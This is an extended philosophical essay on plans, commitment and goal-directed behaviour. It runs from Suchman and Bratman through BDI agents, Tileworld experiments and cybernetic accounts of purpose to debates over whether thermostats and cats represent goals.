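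The anthropologist Lucy Suchman reached a similar view while working at Xerox. Her *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), the thesis behind her 1987 book, begins with Thomas Gladwin's contrast between two kinds of navigator. A European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it. If something unexpected happens, he changes the plan before responding. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off towards his objective and steers by the wind, the waves and the stars. He can point to his destination at any time but cannot describe his course. Suchman thinks all action is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's, even when people have planned it. She compares a plan to a map, which can omit most of the terrain because the traveller will see it.

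Her main evidence comes from people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system treated users' actions as a reflection of their underlying plans, and she found that its insensitivity to their particular circumstances seriously limited it. This is good evidence against building a machine that relies on a plan but detects little of what is happening around it. It is weaker evidence about whether plans guide people, since the users could observe much that the machine couldn't detect.

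The Trukese navigator may have had a plan even though he could not describe his course, because people often cannot describe what they know how to do. Gladwin also saw an advantage in the European method. In a passage quoted at the start of *Plans* (2012), he says that once the European has his plan and his equipment, he can carry it out "with a minimum of thought". We would expect this if, as Bratman holds, plans let people with limited time do some of their thinking in advance.

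Some activities need very little planning. Agre and Chapman's program Pengi played a video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking blocks of ice at them. A planner might work out four steps in advance: move to a block, kick it into line with the bee, move round it and kick it again. Pengi may make the same four moves, but it chooses each one from the positions on the screen at the time, so it has no plan to revise if the bee moves away. It makes the last kick because the block is now in line with the bee, not because that kick is the next step on a list.

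Even so, Agre and Chapman do not conclude that plans are useless. They say that many activities require them, and that Pengi might need one if the game got harder. Chapman takes a stronger position against plans in a later reply to the computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg, saying that they are not necessary, "or necessarily useful", in activity. Ginsberg had objected that *universal plans*, which specify a response to every possible situation, grow exponentially in size, and he extended the objection to Pengi. The table of routes in the grid example has the same problem. Pengi shows that an agent can do without a plan in a fast game where most of what matters is on the screen. Buying a plane ticket in March is different, because nothing around the traveller then shows her that she will need it in June.

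Partial plans avoid some of the objections to treating plans as programs. An agent that expects to fill in details later does not need to foresee or specify everything in advance. Agre and Chapman complain that systems which alternate between planning and acting replan only when something goes wrong, and so miss lucky chances, such as a pen on a desk outside the kitchen when the agent is heading to the kitchen to look for one. But Bratman and colleagues' design includes a component that proposes new options whenever the agent notices a relevant change, whether a threat or an opportunity.

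The objection about reference is harder to answer. A least-commitment planner leaves the choice of pharmacy open, but it chooses from a list of objects that its programmer has already labelled as pharmacies. The errand plan has exactly 20 possible orders, but nobody could list all the ways to follow "down to the end of the street", because a sensible person will leave the pavement if it is full of slush. Human planners also depart from their own rules. Van Wezel and Jorna report in *Binding characteristics for planning diversity* that when professional schedulers can find no acceptable schedule, they often change the constraints to fit a solution they already have in mind. An open plan may therefore contain both choices among known options and wording that its user has to interpret. Partial-order planning explains the open choices well but explains little about how users interpret the wording.

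### How little a plan can contain

A plan can leave out its order, its objects and many of its steps. Van Wezel and Jorna even allow a plan to specify only the intended future state, in which case whoever carries it out must work out how to get there. The partial-order planner begins with something close to this, since its first plan has only a Start and an End.

A bare end can do both of the jobs that Bratman gives to partial plans. Once the traveller has settled on attending the wedding, she has to work out how to get there, and she can turn down other invitations for that day. But calling this end a plan would be misleading. If a friend asked what her plan was and she answered only "to be in Lisbon on Saturday", the friend would still want to know how she meant to get there. Her intention becomes a plan when she settles on at least one step because she expects it to help, such as flying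 instead of taking the train. This is a low threshold, since she can meet it without knowing the airline, the hotel or what she will wear, just as a language model writing verse may have two possible rhyme words available before it settles on one.

How long each gap can stay open depends more on the circumstances than on the plan. The traveller can choose a restaurant when she is hungry. She can wait until June to book a hotel if Lisbon has plenty of rooms, but not if there is a football final that weekend. If she needed a visa that took six weeks, she would have to apply in April, even though nobody would check it until she reached the border.

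## How plans are kept and revised

The traveller buys her ticket in March and flies in June. In the meantime fares will change, other invitations will arrive and some days she will feel less like going. She would gain little from having planned ahead if she reconsidered the trip each time, but if she never reconsidered it, she might turn up at an airport that had closed.

### Disturbance, branching and revision

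Something that follows a set course can depart from it in three ways that look alike to an observer. One is being knocked off course. For example, the robot on the five-by-five grid runs program A, which replays a list of four moves right and four up. If someone lifts the robot back one square after the second move, it finishes the list and stops one square short of the target. The interference changes the robot's path but not its list.

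Now suppose a programmer adds a line to the list telling the robot to go up first and then right if the middle square of the right-hand edge is blocked. The robot checks that square before it sets off, finds a block there and goes up first. This time the change helps it reach the target. The robot is following a *branch*, an alternative that the programmer wrote in beforehand. It carries out the same instructions whichever way it goes, though an observer might think that it had changed its plan.

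If Program B rereads the map before every move, it can detect when a new block on its route means that the remaining steps no longer lead to the target. It then drops those steps and searches for others that lead there. This is *revision*, which means giving up steps because they no longer serve an end, or serve it worse than others would, and choosing new ones to serve that end. Of the three cases, only revision changes the plan itself. A robot knocked off course still has the same steps to carry out, even if they will now fail, and a robot following a branch of its plan still has the same conditional instructions.

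All three could happen on the way to Lisbon. A crowd might sweep the traveller past her gate. She might follow a note in her diary to take a taxi to the airport if it rains. If the airline cancels her flight, she might book a train instead. The note helps only with the problem she foresaw, not with a taxi strike. An investigator can therefore test for revision by making a change the planner is unlikely to have prepared for. This test is not conclusive, because the table of routes stored an answer for every map and matched B on all of them.

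Some revisions change more of a plan than others. A cancelled flight changes only how the traveller gets to Lisbon, whereas moving the wedding to Porto changes her destination too. *Plan Commitment* (Babli, Sapena and Onaindia, 2023) compares making a new plan with repairing the old one when a machine's plan fails. Repair has an advantage when other people have made arrangements around the plan. If the traveller finds a train that arrives when her flight would have, her brother can still meet her as agreed.

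### Why plans need some resistance to change

Suppose each search takes program B as long as one move. If B searches once, the robot arrives after nine units of time, one for the search and eight for the moves. If B searches before every move, the robot arrives after sixteen. If the target disappears after twelve units, the robot that keeps searching will miss it, even if every search confirmed the same route. But the robot that searches only once will run into any block that someone later puts in its way. If B searches before the first and fifth moves, the robot arrives after ten units, and the second search detects any block that appeared ahead during the first half of the journey.

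A plan that someone reconsiders at every moment doesn't settle what they will do, because each action depends on a new decision. Other people couldn't rely on it either.

Ideally, the traveller would reconsider only when doing so would lead her to a better plan, but she often can't tell whether it would without reconsidering. Bratman's solution is that people rely on habits. He calls a plan's resistance to reconsideration its *stability*, which comes in degrees. Makowski (2016) quotes his examples in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*. One person might reopen a plan when things differ slightly from what she expected, and another only after something as extreme as an earthquake. Someone who is very watchful for danger might reconsider a trip to the library because of a smog alert. Her watchfulness may keep her safe, but it may also make her so fearful that it harms her in the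 long run.

Bratman counts a habit as reasonable if it serves the person well over many occasions, and leaving a plan alone on one occasion as reasonable if it results from such a habit. Suppose the traveller never looks at fares after buying her ticket, and in April the price halves when she could still have got a refund. She would have done better to look, but she wasn't irrational, because checking fares every day for three months would normally take more time than the savings were worth.

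Makowski also sets out three reasons Bratman gives for keeping plans stable. Acting on a plan can change the world in ways that make continuing more sensible, which Bratman calls a *snowball effect*. Once the traveller has paid for her flight, for example, the train has to be much better to be worth taking. Reconsidering also takes time and attention, and may force her to rethink other plans that depend on this one. Finally, people with limited time do better overall if they are somewhat inclined by habit to leave plans alone.

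Makowski thinks this account leaves out some important cases. Bratman assumed for simplicity that people abandon an intention only after some form of reconsideration, though he accepted that in an earthquake someone might abandon her intention to play bridge without reconsidering it. Makowski argues that smaller disruptions of this kind are common in travel, business and politics. He therefore adds a norm of *plasticity*, the readiness to modify a plan in response to new information about one's surroundings. A plastic planner deliberately leaves some of the means open and has alternatives in mind.

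In one of Makowski's examples, a man plans a holiday in Japan as part of a larger plan to see Asia. If his usual airline goes on strike, he can fly with another. If a tsunami floods the area he meant to visit, he can start planning a trip to Singapore. Makowski contrasts him with Mark, a businessman who prepares his staff and pays for advertising ahead of a merger without considering any alternative. The other company then finds a better opportunity and withdraws, and Mark's company makes a huge loss.

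Makowski is right that the best degree of stability depends on how fast the planner's surroundings change, and experiments with simulated agents support him. It is less clear that his examples involve no reconsideration. Someone who hears about a tsunami and starts planning a trip to Singapore seems to have reconsidered, if only briefly, and switching to a second airline he already had in mind is close to following a branch of his plan. Plasticity is perhaps most useful as advice about what to do before anything goes wrong. Mark's mistake was to commit so much to the merger without an alternative.

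### Whether having a plan is a reason to keep it

These arguments for stability depend on the disadvantages of reconsidering a plan and of changing course. Suppose someone has already reconsidered, and she would lose nothing by changing course. Does having had the plan still give her any reason to follow it?

In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you earn the money, you will receive it before the afternoon, and you don't have to drink the toxin to keep it. By the afternoon, then, drinking it would only make you ill. If you realize this tonight, it is hard to see how you could form the intention to drink it.

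Bratman applies his two levels only where a person keeps a plan without deliberating about it. If she does deliberate, and sees that drinking will only make her ill, a generally useful habit of sticking to plans does not make drinking reasonable. Bratman wanted to avoid what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called "rule-worship", following a useful rule even when one can see that breaking it would do more good. In 1992 he contrasted his position with an unrestricted version he found in Edward McClennen's work, in which the habit's usefulness justifies keeping the plan in every case. Bratman conjectured that the unrestricted version might be better for designing an artificial planner, though not for people.

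DeHelian and McClennen replied that McClennen had defended a different view, known as *resolute choice*. They claimed that it reduces Smart's problem as well as Bratman's own view does, that Bratman could adopt it without giving up anything central to his theory, and that it needs no separate standards for people and machines. A resolute person picks a whole plan for its results and then carries it out because she has adopted it, even if she would choose differently when starting afresh. She could win the million and then drink the toxin, whereas a planner who knows that she will reconsider and refuse to drink seems unable to win it. Resolute people therefore do better in this puzzle, but that does not settle whether a person should drink the toxin in the afternoon, when the money is hers either way.

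Niko Kolodny doubts more generally that people have any reason to keep their plans coherent just for the sake of coherence. If the traveller has good reasons to go to Lisbon, they are also reasons to book a flight, and if she has no good reason to go, having planned the trip does not give her one. He has described caring about coherence for its own sake as a concern for "psychic tidiness", and raised the worry that it would be "fetishistic".

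Bratman (2017) answers this kind of doubt in *Rational Planning Agency*. He accepts that the practical benefits of being a planner do not fully explain why someone should be consistent or stable in a particular case, and he adds a further reason based on self-governance. People govern their own lives partly through their plans, and he argues that the norms of consistency, coherence and stability track the conditions for doing so, both at a single time and over time. This leads to what he calls "a modest plan conservatism".

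This matters most when neither option is better. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Suppose he decides to stay, nothing changes, and a month later the case for leaving seems as strong as before. Bratman holds that the earlier decision still matters, because someone who keeps switching is not governing his life over time. A sceptic could reply that the student has a reason to avoid switching only if he cares about that kind of self-governance, or if switching would hurt his mother or waste his efforts. The dispute makes little practical difference for most plans. The traveller, for example, has paid for a ticket and told her brother she is coming, which gives her enough reason not to change her mind on a whim.

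### A logic of commitment

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, tried to define commitment precisely enough to guide the design of artificial agents. Their basic notion is the *persistent goal*:

`(P-GOAL x p) ≡ (GOAL x (LATER p)) ∧ (BEL x ¬p) ∧ [BEFORE ((BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p)) ¬(GOAL x (LATER p))]`

Here x is the agent and p is the state of affairs it wants to bring about. BEL means "believes", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and □ means "always", so □¬p means that p will never be true. LATER p means that p is false now but will be true at some later time. In words, x has a persistent goal that p if

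- x has the goal that p become true later,
- x believes that p is not true yet, and
- before x drops the goal, x must come to believe either that p is true or that it never will be.

Leask's *GROVE*, a thesis on how artificial agents revise their intentions, describes a Mars rover that collects rocks and takes them to a bin. One rock turns out to be the tip of a huge buried boulder, so the rover can drop the goal of collecting it, since that is impossible. Later the rover's wheels slip and a rock falls into the bin. The rover can drop the goal of collecting that rock too, because it has achieved it, though not in the way it planned. Another rock falls on the ground. Collecting that one is still possible, so the rover should keep the goal and find new steps, such as picking the rock up again. An agent can thus keep a goal while frequently revising the steps towards it.

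To get from commitment to intention, Cohen and Levesque add a condition about what the agent believes when it acts. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate the definition for intending to do an action a:

`(INTEND₁ x a) ≡ (P-GOAL x (DONE x (BEL x (HAPPENS x a))?; a))`

The question mark turns the belief into a test that the agent has to pass, and the semicolon means "and then". So x is committed to having done a immediately after believing that it was about to do a. If the traveller means to press "buy" and the cat steps on the key first, she has not done what she intended. Under the longer definition, for intending an outcome, the agent is committed to doing something that brings the outcome about, having believed beforehand that there was some way to do so and accepted the way it actually happens.

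Under the theory, an agent can also foresee a side effect without intending it. The traveller may expect the flight to tire her, but if she arrives well rested, she will not look for another way to get tired.

In 1992, the computer scientist Munindar Singh identified three problems with treating intentions as persistent goals. First, an agent that has just done something cannot immediately intend to do it again, because a persistent goal requires the agent to believe it has not yet achieved that goal. Creel and colleagues solve this by tying each action to an expected result. A lumberjack can intend one stroke after another because each is meant to make a deeper cut. Second, Singh showed that, under certain assumptions, persistent goals would come true even if the agent did nothing. Creel and colleagues therefore add the assumption that agents do not put off acting for ever. Third, Singh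 objected that an agent could not pursue several intentions at once without knowing in advance how to fit their steps together. Creel and colleagues respond with a weaker kind of intention for the future, which does not require a complete plan.

A more basic objection is that people also drop goals that they could still achieve. Suppose the traveller has a persistent goal of being in Lisbon, and her brother calls off the wedding. She is not in Lisbon yet and could still get there, so by the definition she must keep the goal. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, describe an agent with this sort of commitment as fanatically committed. Cohen and Levesque's *relativised* version adds a condition q, which can be the reason for having the goal:

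`(P-R-GOAL x p q) ≡ (GOAL x (LATER p)) ∧ (BEL x ¬p) ∧ [BEFORE ((BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p) ∨ (BEL x ¬q)) ¬(GOAL x (LATER p))]`

The agent may now also drop the goal when it believes that q is false. If q is "my brother is getting married in Lisbon", the traveller can stay home once he calls off the wedding. She can drop the trip for something better only if q is something like "nothing better has come up". That meets the objection, but it leaves open how often she should check whether q is still true. If she has to keep comparing the trip with everything else she might do, her commitment saves her very little thought. Bratman's habits of reconsideration are meant to settle how often she checks.

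### The belief-desire-intention loop

A *belief-desire-intention* agent, or BDI agent, is a program that keeps separate records of its beliefs about the world, the outcomes it desires and the actions it has settled on. Georgeff and Lansky (1987), in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, describe a mobile robot that works this way. Because the program represents these attitudes explicitly, it can reason about them and change them. Creel (2005) says in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, a thesis with the same title as the later paper, that Georgeff and Lansky's system was first used to detect faults on the Space Shuttle.

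Designs vary, but a typical agent repeats the following cycle, with Leask's rover as the example:

1. It reads its sensors and updates its beliefs. The rover notices an interesting rock that it had not detected before.
2. It works out its options, given its beliefs and its existing intentions. It could collect the new rock or carry on as before.
3. It settles on one or more options as intentions. Before adding the rock, the rover checks that it can reach it and has room for it along with the others.
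4. It finds a plan for its intentions, which may be partial.
5. It carries out the next step.
6. It reads its sensors again and updates its beliefs. It drops any intention that it has achieved or now believes impossible, and if the remaining steps will no longer work, it revises them.
7. It decides whether to reconsider its intentions. If so, it goes back to step 2. If not, it continues with step 5.

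Deciding whether to reconsider a plan has to be quick. If it took as long as reconsidering, the agent might as well reconsider every time.

Rao and Georgeff distinguished three strategies for giving up intentions. A *blindly* committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it, so it would go on trying to collect the buried boulder. A *single-minded* agent also gives up intentions it believes it cannot achieve, and an *open-minded* agent gives up those that no longer match its goals as well. Leask notes that single-minded commitment resembles Cohen and Levesque's fanatical kind, and open-minded commitment their relativised kind.

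### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

How often an agent should reconsider its plans is partly an empirical question. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff studied it in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), using a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated world. In the original Tileworld, an agent moves around a grid, avoids obstacles and scores points by pushing tiles into holes. Objects appear and disappear as it works, so a hole may vanish before the agent gets there, or a better one may appear nearby.

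Kinny and Georgeff compared *bold* agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with *cautious* agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They varied how fast the world changed and how much time the agent needed to make a plan. When the world changed slowly, the bold agent did better, because the cautious one wasted time reviewing plans that were still good. When it changed fast, the cautious agent tended to do better, because it could drop a goal that had disappeared and pursue new ones while the bold agent kept following its outdated plan. Longer planning times favoured boldness, since each review then took longer.

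They also tested agents that reconsidered in response to particular events instead of at fixed intervals. Leask reports that agents that immediately gave up impossible intentions beat blindly committed agents in most cases, and that the best strategy was to reconsider when certain kinds of change occurred. This is close to Bratman's idea of a good habit, in which some events prompt the agent to think again, but it does not keep asking whether its plan is still the best one.

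In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the test in a more complicated Tileworld. Her agent had to buy fuel, which it burned faster when it carried more tiles. It could build stockpiles of tiles as well as fill holes, and it scored more if a tile's shape matched the hole. She tested fourteen levels of commitment at eleven rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 time steps for each combination. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered its plan before finishing it, while the least committed one stopped to consider every change it noticed.

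The most committed agent had the higher average score at every rate of change, though the difference was not statistically significant in the slowest world or the fastest. In the slowest world, an agent could sometimes complete every task, and scores varied widely. In the fastest, both agents failed at nearly everything. Between these extremes, the advantage of commitment rose and then fell as the rate of change increased. Pollack attributes this to two opposing effects. As the world speeds up, there are more options to think about and less time to respond, so thinking less helps. But the agent can also complete a smaller share of its tasks, so missing a good opportunity does more harm.

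Pollack presents her results as replicating and extending Kinny and Georgeff's, since both experiments showed that commitment can improve performance. Unlike them, however, she found no rate of change at which cautious agents did better. This may be because her committed agent, which normally ignored options that conflicted with its plans, could still consider one that looked important enough. Her richer world also gave a cautious agent more to deliberate about. The experiments therefore don't establish a general rate of change at which agents should become cautious.

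The agent in Tileworld works alone, so it also lacks one of the main reasons people keep their plans, which is that others rely on them. An agent that others relied on might do better to reconsider its plans less often than these results suggest, or at least to tell the others whenever it changed them.

In later experiments, Martijn Schut and Michael Wooldridge let the agent estimate whether reconsidering was worthwhile by comparing the expected benefit of revising its intentions with the time this would take. Leask reports that the agent became less committed as the world changed faster, without anyone setting its level of commitment in advance. Schut, Wooldridge and colleagues then worked out a policy for reconsidering before the agent started, so that it only had to apply the policy while running. Agents given a policy acted more effectively than those that made the estimate while running,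 but the total cost of their actions was higher.

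## Whether goal-seeking needs a representation of the goal

The Mars rover keeps a record of the rocks it has selected to collect, and when something goes wrong it searches for new steps that fit the record. A thermostat doesn't plan, but it also corrects its behaviour towards a goal. On one influential view, a system needs only to correct its behaviour in this way to have a purpose. If that is right, it doesn't need an internal representation of its goal.

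### Purpose as feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gave this view its best-known form. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener's war work with Bigelow on a device for anti-aircraft guns that had to predict where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived. The paper counts behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. For a torpedo that seeks its target, this condition is hitting the ship. A clock is orderly but not purposeful, because its movement does not lead towards any particular final condition.

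Suppose a missile homes in on the heat of an aircraft's engine. Its sensor measures the angle between the missile's direction of flight and the direction of the heat. If the heat is ten degrees to the left, the fins turn the missile left. As the angle shrinks, the corrections become gentler, and at zero the fins straighten. If the pilot swerves, the missile turns again. This is negative feedback, because each correction works against the error that prompted it. If the corrections are too strong, the missile overshoots, as Wiener's gun did. Rosenblueth and his co-authors saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

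A simple homing missile chases the aircraft's current position, and an amoeba likewise follows whatever it is reacting to, but a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse is about to be. Rosenblueth and colleagues treated this kind of prediction as a further refinement of feedback. They claimed that all purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some time, though not necessarily throughout. A frog's strike at a fly, for example, is too fast for new information about the fly to reach the frog's muscles during the strike.

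The proposal is attractive because it applies to both animals and machines, and because an investigator can test it by moving the target, much as Fabre moved the wasp's cricket.

### Pendulums and compasses

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that the 1943 paper's account was too broad. The paper defined behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. Taylor pointed out that a perfectly still object would then be behaving whenever things moved around it, as a parked car would each time a bus went past. The account also makes purpose almost as common as behaviour. Tugby, in *Teleology*, cites Taylor's example of a pendulum that is disturbed by a gust of wind and swings less and less until it hangs at its lowest point again. Few people would say the pendulum was trying to reach that point, even though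 it returns there from many different positions.

In their reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor seemed to "emphatically object" to nearly everything in the paper he was criticizing. Simple cases did not much trouble them, though, and Tugby notes that they seemed happy to count a magnetic compass as goal-directed.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring the parts of a goal-directed system to be independent of each other until something connects them. On a steam engine, for example, a governor with spinning arms reduces the steam when the engine runs too fast. With the governor disconnected, the engine can run at any speed whatever the arms are doing. A pendulum fails the requirement because the laws of motion fix both the push on it and the pull that brings it back, so nobody can disconnect the two. Requiring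 a sensor and a feedback loop also excludes the pendulum. Even so, *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* quotes Nagel as calling it an open question whether the line between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis.

A defender of the feedback account could accept that purpose comes in degrees and that a compass has very little of it. Explaining how something can seek a target that isn't there is much harder.

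### The empty mousehole

A cat crouches by a mousehole, waiting to catch a mouse, but the mouse left yesterday, so there is no mouse to send her signals. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pressed this problem of the missing target around 1960. It goes deeper than ordinary failure. A missile that follows a decoy has failed to hit the aircraft whose heat it was tracking a moment earlier, whereas the cat has no mouse to miss. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the similar case of a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up.

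The signals might come from the hole, which the cat can see and smell, but then the hole would be her goal, and she has already reached it. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, offer a subtler version of this reply. They reject the view that only beings with intentions have goals, and explain goal-directedness by a larger "field" that surrounds a thing and steers it back when it strays, as chemical gradients steer cells in an embryo. A lingering smell of mouse might be such a field. It would explain why the cat stays near the hole, but it would keep her there just as well if she only wanted to enjoy the smell.

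Another reply is that the cat's goal depends on what she would do in other circumstances. If a mouse came out, she would pounce. Tugby discusses this reply using another of Scheffler's examples, a dog that is shut in a cave and paws at the door. On this reply, the dog's goal is to get out because it would leave if the door opened. But suppose the door opens and the dog stays in because it feels freezing air on its nose. Even so, it was trying to get out a moment earlier. We could say that the dog would leave unless its goal changed, but that uses the notion of a goal to explain what a goal is. Another difficulty is that the cat would also drink a saucer of milk if someone put it beside her, but she isn't waiting for milk.

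In *Cognitive ethology*, Bennett describes a goal as a dependable pattern: whenever doing something would bring the goal about, the animal does it if it can. An animal whose goal is to eat, for example, will kill when killing would lead to eating. This pattern gives us no reason to expect a cat to wait at an empty mousehole, since waiting there would not lead to a mouse. The cat waits because she takes waiting to lead to a mouse, which illustrates why the pattern needs the theory of belief and desire that Bennett meant to base on it.

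Okasha concludes that a system's behaviour, actual and hypothetical, leaves its goal too uncertain, and that it is better to appeal directly to what is inside the system. Woodfield had already done this in *Teleology* (1976). According to Okasha, Woodfield holds that our core idea of having a goal is the idea of wanting something, and that we extend it to processes that come from an inner state sufficiently like wanting.

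This solves the problem of the missing target because a representation can be of something absent. People draw unicorns, and the traveller can want a seat on a flight that no longer exists. If some state of the cat's brain represents catching a mouse and keeps her at the hole, then she is after a mouse whether or not there is one. She isn't after milk, because the state doesn't represent getting milk.

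Nagel objected that a tadpole's growth into a frog is goal-directed although nothing in its genes is much like a desire. Okasha agrees that this growth is not much like deliberately pursuing a goal, but he doubts that tadpoles growing, bodies keeping warm and people writing articles form a single natural class. They may have little in common except that they remind us of someone acting on purpose. He also notes that a representation does not have to be conscious, so crediting the cat with one assumes less than it may seem to.

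If a cat waiting at a mousehole has a goal, she can have it without feedback from it. But her waiting does not prove that cats represent mice, because a whiff of mouse that triggered an hour of crouching would keep her there just as long.

### Direction of fit

If the cat does represent a mouse, she may do so in two ways, by believing that there is a mouse in the hole and by aiming to catch it. Either the belief or the aim can fail to match the world, but different things then need to change. In Anscombe's example, a man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. If the man's list has butter on it and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't put it right by altering the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record.

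Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. A belief should match the world, while an aim should lead the animal to make the world match it. When the cat finds the hole empty, she should stop believing there is a mouse in it, but she can still want a mouse and try the hole by the shed.

Sometimes a single state both represents how things are and directs action. Ruth Millikan's example is the dance a honeybee uses to inform other bees where there is nectar and direct them to it. She thinks a bee that understands the dance needs only one inner state, which both represents where the nectar is and guides the flight. We need not credit the bee with a belief about nectar, a desire for nectar and a decision to go.

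A thermostat seems to have states with both directions of fit. Its temperature reading changes to match the room, and the room changes to match the dial setting. So either the dial setting represents a goal, or direction of fit is not enough to make something a representation.

### Testing the thermostat's dial

Tugby discusses the philosopher Frederick Adams's proposal that the position of a thermostat's dial represents its target. The dial represents the target for people, who can read the number printed beside it. *Teleosemantics* calls it a natural first thought that all representation depends on interpretation, just as an English sentence means what it does because English speakers understand it that way. But the thermostat would work just as well if someone scraped the numbers off, so the relevant question is what the dial does for the thermostat.

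In a simple model, a metal strip bends as the room warms up, until it breaks an electrical contact and the boiler goes off. Turning the dial changes how far the strip has to bend. Twenty degrees is therefore a *set point*, the value at which the switch flips. The dial's position helps to cause the boiler to go on and off, but plenty of things cause behaviour without representing anything. An inner state has a better claim to represent an end if it meets three conditions:

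- It can stand for a state of affairs that is absent, including one that never comes about.
- The system uses it to select means, choosing actions according to whether they would bring that state of affairs about.
- It can combine with changing information, so that the same end leads to different actions as the facts change.

The dial does fairly well at representing something absent. It can stay at 20 while the room is at 17, and if the boiler has broken, the room may never reach 20. But it's unclear which absent state the dial stands for. If someone puts a lamp next to the thermostat, the strip bends and the heating goes off, though most of the room is cold. The dial could stand for a warm room or just for a bent strip, and the thermostat's behavior doesn't settle which.

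A thermostat's dial doesn't select the means of reaching the set temperature. The thermostat can switch on only one device, and would do so even if that moved the room further from the set temperature. If an electrician mistakenly connected it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, the air conditioner would start when the room got too cold and keep running as the room got colder.

The dial setting also doesn't combine with any information except the current temperature. At a given temperature, the thermostat does the same thing whether or not a window is open or the owner will be away until Sunday.

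A more elaborate heating controller could meet all three conditions. Suppose its owner sets it to reach 20 degrees by seven in the morning. It has stored how fast the house warms up with the boiler and with an electric heater. It checks the weather forecast and the price of electricity, then starts the cheaper of the two heat sources in time to finish by seven. If the boiler fails, it uses the heater, and on a mild night it starts later. Program B's record of the target square also meets the conditions, since B combines it with whatever map it reads to choose a route. A system can represent an end in this sense without consciousness or language.

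Okasha describes one way that representing a goal could produce goal-directed behaviour. The system compares an inner state that represents the goal with its actual state, then alters that actual state accordingly. A thermostat nearly fits this description, even though its actions don't depend on which actions would achieve the goal, so comparison alone is too weak a test.

Tugby is sceptical that a thermostat represents anything except by analogy with creatures that have minds. He also worries that the idea of representation may already contain the idea of purpose. This worry applies to the conditions above, because a means is always a means to an end. It would still apply if we said that the controller predicts the result of each action and takes one whose predicted result matches its stored target, because a prediction is itself a representation. The conditions can distinguish a represented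 end from a set point, but they therefore don't explain purpose without relying on the idea of purpose.

Applying the criteria to the cat requires an experiment, such as letting her see the mouse leave by a different hole and watching whether she moves. In a stricter test called outcome devaluation, psychologists make a reward unattractive to a rat and check whether the rat still works for it.

### Goals without representations

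Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that behaviour is for the sake of a result if it tends to produce that result and occurs because of that tendency. A cat crouches by mouseholes because crouching there tends to lead to mice, so it is crouching for the sake of getting mice even when the hole is empty. A thermostat switches on the boiler because boilers tend to warm rooms, which is why its designers connected the two. On Wright's view, both act for the sake of an end without having to represent it.

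Mayr's program was one answer to the puzzle of how a later result could explain what an animal does now, and another appeals to history. Millikan (1989) explains a thing's function partly by the past performances that account for its existence. Similarly, the cat may crouch because she has caught mice that way before, or because her ancestors did.

But the history of a behaviour may not settle what the animal's goal is. Okasha discusses Wright's own example of plankton that move up and down as the daylight changes. According to Wright, their goal is to keep the light around them constant, and the function of the movement is to maintain their oxygen supply. Experimenters can check the goal with lamps. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but he agrees that goal and function can differ. If the movement exists because it protects plankton from predators, then the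 goal Wright identified, constant light, does not explain why the movement exists.

Wright's view also has trouble with hopeless projects. Tugby mentions scientists who search for an element that does not exist. Their search has no tendency to succeed, so no such tendency can explain it. They search because they believe they might find the element. Wright has to allow that in such cases a belief about the result explains the behavior, and a belief is a representation.

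For Daniel Dennett, having a goal means behaving in ways that can be reliably predicted by assuming that goal. An observer takes what he calls the *intentional stance* by working out what a system ought to believe and want in its situation, then predicting that it will do whatever makes sense given those beliefs and wants. If we suppose that a cat wants a mouse and believes there is one in the hole, we can predict that she will keep still, pounce if something stirs and eventually give up. These predictions can succeed whether or not there is a mouse. Dennett was willing to treat a thermostat as a very simple case of a system with goals, but not a lectern. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is because it wants to, but we could make the same prediction without mentioning wants. Other researchers have since turned the idea into numerical scores for goals.

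The table of routes is a harder case for Dennett. It behaves exactly as program B does, so he must either credit the table with B's goal or show that its behaviour is easy enough to predict in some other way. He also needs to explain why the predictions succeed. Dennett expected that where the intentional stance works well for a complicated system, investigators would try to interpret some of its inner states as representations. Woodfield would agree about the cat, but he treats the inner state as more basic and successful prediction as evidence for it. Okasha thinks Dennett may well be right that there is no sharp line between real and apparent goals, though there can still be clear cases of each. If something behaved in every respect as though it had a goal, no experiment on its behaviour could show that it lacked one.

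The roboticist Rodney Brooks challenged the need for representation by building robots with no central model of the world. The robots he designed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s had layers of fairly direct connections between sensing and acting. One layer might stop the robot bumping into things while another made it wander about. A robot from his laboratory called Herbert collected empty drink cans from people's offices. One part steered the robot towards anything shaped like a can and stopped it in front of the object, but sent no message to the arm. The arm began to reach when the wheels stopped turning, and the fingers closed when something came between them.

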